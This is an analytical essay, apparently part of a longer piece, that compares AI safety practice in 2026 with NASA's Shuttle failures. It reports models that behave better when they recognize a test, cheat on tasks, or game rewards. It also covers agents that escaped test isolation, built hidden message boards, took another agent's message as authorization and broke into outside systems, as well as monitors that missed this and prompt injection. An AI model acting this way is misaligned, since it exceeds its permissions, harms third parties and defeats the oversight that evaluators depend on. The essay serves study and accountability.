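Developers test every new model, so they have more evidence than the record of past releases. A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. NASA's ground firings differed from flights because crews had packed the putty by hand. Unlike an O-ring, a model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently.

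Anthropic looks for it in audits that put a model into simulated situations designed to bring out bad behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts at that level for four models released within a few months of one another:

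| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't show how the choices changed. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

Which tests a model recognizes also matters. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency that appears in 1 of every 100 situations it takes to be real, and a developer runs 1,000 tests. If the model recognizes a random 43% of them, it takes the other 570 to be real, and the chance that the tendency never appears is only about 1 in 300. But if it recognizes precisely the high-stakes tests in which the tendency would have appeared, the tendency will not appear however many tests the developer runs.

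An informal experiment suggests that a recent model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs told them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs when not told this and 7% when told. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. A tester who relied only on the runs in which the model was told would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of nearly five.

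Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't built as a trap, so part of its apparent improvement may come from recognizing traps. The work took a couple of days and covered few tasks, and its author calls it very tentative.

In some tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to correct for this problem by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. The model then cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions, but its tendencies to deceive or seek power changed little. This is fairly good news, though Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real.

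Its main safeguard was to monitor the model's behavior in real work for Anthropic's staff, where the model has no test to recognize. This work rarely includes the strange or extreme situations in which a hidden tendency might matter most, so monitoring it provides the strongest evidence about ordinary conditions.

### Where AI differs from the Shuttle

AI developers' biggest advantage over NASA is probably how easily they can test. NASA couldn't fly hundreds of Shuttles without crews to see how many failed, while a developer can run a model through thousands of tasks before any customer uses it. Developers can also deliberately train a model to misbehave and check whether their auditors notice, which is rather like fitting a bad O-ring to a test joint. Anthropic had done this in four exercises by April 2026. The audits found the misalignment in the earlier exercises but missed it in the latest,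 in which the model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Other monitoring caught the behavior.

So a count of 20 releases leaves out most of a developer's evidence. But thousands of tests can share one weakness. If they are all too short, as OpenAI's were for its long-running model, or if the model recognizes them all as tests, running more of the same tests adds very little evidence.

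Models also fail in small ways very often, and developers can study complete transcripts of these failures. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But NASA also had detailed measurements of its small failures, and its managers found them reassuring. Searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four.

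The developers have sometimes responded to such failures better than NASA did. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low because the incidents had made it less certain. NASA, by contrast, mostly changed its labels for foam to less serious ones.

A Shuttle launch committed the whole crew and vehicle at once, but a developer can widen access to a model in stages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical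 hacking abilities. Experience at each stage can help show whether to widen access further, just as a self-driving car's first safe miles can justify a somewhat larger fleet.

However, staged release does little to reduce risks inside the company. Anthropic's own staff were the first to use Mythos Preview and used it widely, and the company's analysis of that model considered only risks from internal use. If the main danger is that a model tampers with its developer's systems or safety research, that danger begins before release. Counting releases would then miss some trials, because a model that is never released to the public is also a trial.

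Developers can also withdraw or change a model after release, which NASA could not do with a Shuttle once the boosters had ignited. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that can halt a session. When it replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

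But a pause helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the harm is reversible. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A repaired model is also a new version that needs its own evidence of safety. OpenAI reported no serious breach of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but several weeks is a very short period to judge from.

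AI developers have no known counterpart to the O-ring. NASA knew which joint was eroding and could measure the damage to a thousandth of an inch. NASA's argument from past success concerned a known fault, so a developer that releases a model with no known dangerous fault isn't making quite the same mistake.

This difference is less reassuring than it sounds. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published Feynman's warning that having escaped a danger before guarantees nothing "unless it is completely understood". NASA's engineers could cut an O-ring and find out how much damage it would survive. Anthropic describes its own study of the internal workings of recent models as limited, and nobody can yet examine a model's workings and show why it won't pursue a harmful goal. Developers also know about some faults, such as a tendency to work around restrictions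 to finish a task. If they keep releasing models with that tendency because it has done little harm so far, their reasoning will be much closer to NASA's.

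## Warning signs in AI systems and how developers respond

By December 2026, AI developers had reported enough faults in their own models to compare them with the space shuttle's O-ring erosion and foam loss. Faults alone don't make the comparison fair, because every complex system has some. NASA's mistake was to keep flying without finding the cause, while loosening its standard to accept the damage. For each AI case, the useful questions are whether the developer found the cause, whether it delayed anything while it looked, and whether it tightened or loosened its standard.

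### Prompt injection

In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction, such as "forward the user's private files", in a web page or e-mail that an AI agent will read. The attack can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to this weakness. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable, although the models don't consistently follow instructions. Rehberger argues that because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies become less careful or skip human oversight, and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".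 Simon Willison, a programmer who had worried about this for some time, asked whether anyone would care until an attack did real economic harm.

Past success is even weaker evidence here than it was for the Shuttle, because an attacker can choose when to strike. A thief may ignore an agent that only summarizes web pages and attack it once it can make payments. But people have had reasons to attack these systems for several years, so the lack of a widely reported loss by late 2025 was some evidence that large attacks were difficult. Rehberger's charge is also general, and to prove it against a particular company, a critic would have to show that the company dropped a check because earlier runs had gone well.

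A related weakness did cause trouble in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on another company's systems. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization. As in the usual kind of prompt injection, the agent treated text it had read as an instruction from someone entitled to give one, though here no attacker had planted the message. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

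### The Hugging Face intrusion

The two agents were taking part in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, mostly on a model it never meant to release. OpenAI expected the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. The warning signs had begun about six weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

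| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service | The security team repaired the service, and the tests resumed |
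| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July most resembles NASA's conduct. OpenAI repaired the service before it understood what the damage meant, much as NASA's technicians had done with tiles after STS-7. The agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board on July 8, the day OpenAI finished the repair.

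However, OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board. If so, they can't have come to accept it as normal, and poor communication explains their mistake better than normalization does. The decision on June 27 is harder to judge because Axios doesn't report why the staff still let the test run after finding the message board. If they continued because the agents had done no harm so far, they were arguing from past success.

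OpenAI found several causes. In training, its models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions. Some of the test tasks may also have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the tests without the safeguards it gives customers. When it later applied its current monitoring system to the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

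OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas Thiokol's engineers and Columbia's debris team had to prove danger before anyone would act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. That is a substantial increase, and a few years without incident could make it look unnecessary, as the Shuttle's software tests came to look to some managers.

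### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them connected. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but in August Anthropic found a fourth from January.

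A record of clean tests can contain failures that nobody has looked for. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins when they happened, and neither did the first two organizations the company managed to reach. NASA found two losses of ramp foam only when it searched old pictures after the Columbia accident.

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about 1 in 23,500, involved a break-in. Like NASA's count of 112 flights without serious foam damage, this rate is misleading, because probably few of the runs combined an open connection with a task that the model couldn't solve by permitted means. When Anthropic recreated such conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

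In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it recognized that the target was real. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the first diagnosis. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. Researchers also reran the newest model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns, which showed that Anthropic had mistaken a lucky outcome for a sign of progress.

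Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The pattern is fairly similar to the history of the O-rings, in which NASA knew about slight damage, kept flying and then found worse damage. Anthropic also stressed that the incidents weren't a new kind of misalignment, which resembles NASA's label "in-family". But NASA used that label to close its inquiries into foam, while Anthropic said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

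Anthropic has not found a single root cause. Two models it has since released, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated tests. Anthropic called this rate concerning but was unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior. It therefore relies partly on safeguards outside the model. In its tests, a new system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated. NASA learned from the second O-ring in the booster joint that a backup adds less safety than it seems to if it can fail for the same reason as the part it protects.

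Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records, and later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It has since resumed the tests and most of the training under tighter controls. In its accounts of the response, Anthropic mentions no delay to a model's release.

### Outside investigators and the European Commission

Both companies let outsiders examine these incidents, though largely on terms the companies had agreed to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks, in which its employees may share confidential information.

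METR has already published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this claim. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither.

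Anthropic was less open about how much AI is speeding up its research. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

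METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. NASA's safety offices lacked this kind of independence because much of their money came from the programs they were supposed to check.

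In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

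The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales but exempts research. The European Commission may argue that the incidents show a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the law applies, because the agents did the damage during tests in both incidents.

### Faults in system cards and in training

Most faults that developers report are milder than these break-ins. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took reckless actions such as searching for users' login credentials. Anthropic counts these actions among the milder behavior it had already described in system cards.

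Developers have sometimes acted on small faults before those faults caused any known harm. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

By spring, Anthropic was adding training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and returned those to use only after fixing them. Even so, reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer.

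Anthropic also tested how much harm such flaws could do. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's publicly available models did nothing as severe in the hacking simulations. NASA fired foam at a wing panel for the same purpose, but only after losing Columbia. Anthropic also published its experiment only after the summer's incidents.

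OpenAI reports a large improvement in the behavior behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which a model faced very hard tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In Astra's system card, OpenAI credits the improvement to changes at several stages of training, from the choice of data to the grading of the model's work.

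These tests are much better evidence of a repair than a few months without an incident would be, because they recreated the conditions that had caused trouble. But even 100 tests without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. The tests also looked for a fault that OpenAI already knew about.

### Promises to pause

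Developers publish frameworks for what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Like NASA's launch constraints, these frameworks are useful only if they sometimes stop a developer from going ahead. Changing a framework isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a developer may learn that a threshold measures the wrong thing. One way to tell whether evidence or pressure led a developer to change a threshold is to check whether its reason relates to how dangerous the model is.

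Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, once committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. The company dropped this commitment in the February 2026 version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

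That argument would apply however dangerous the model was, so Anthropic relaxed this commitment because of competition rather than new evidence about risk. The argument may still be right, because Anthropic has competitors, while NASA had none ready to launch an equally dangerous Shuttle if it waited for warmer weather. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports and moved toward outside review, which gave METR material to assess and criticize.

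OpenAI has changed its Preparedness Framework too. The 2023 version allowed release only if OpenAI rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. The April 2025 version instead based the decision on whether the safeguards were sufficient. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, an exception that again depends on competition rather than on evidence about the danger.

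In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and, according to Fortune (2026), said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the company's framework. Clarifying a rule can be legitimate, but doing so at the time of a launch invites suspicion. On the night before Challenger's flight, Mulloy similarly offered an interpretation of the boosters' temperature limit that allowed the launch. A developer can avoid this suspicion by settling what a rule means before it has to apply the rule to a model.

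The framework did restrain OpenAI in August, when the company slowed work on Astra without waiting for proof that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The delay was short, but Mulloy's constraint on the O-rings had not delayed any of six consecutive flights, because he waived it each time.

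OpenAI has made the framework stricter by requiring stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. It plans to revise the framework again.

Restricting a model's release works only if unauthorized users can't get around the restrictions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview. Within days, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), it was investigating a report that an unauthorized group had gained access through a contractor's systems.

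### Departures from OpenAI

Several people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI had left by August 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four such departures. The list alone doesn't show that they disagreed with the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they pause for a fixed period.

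As Axios pointed out, companies may not take that time. Market pressure will affect how long any pause lasts. OpenAI said in September that more capable models require a willingness to slow down when safeguards aren't sufficient. The August pause is evidence of that willingness, but one pause can't show what the company will do the next time a delay is expensive.
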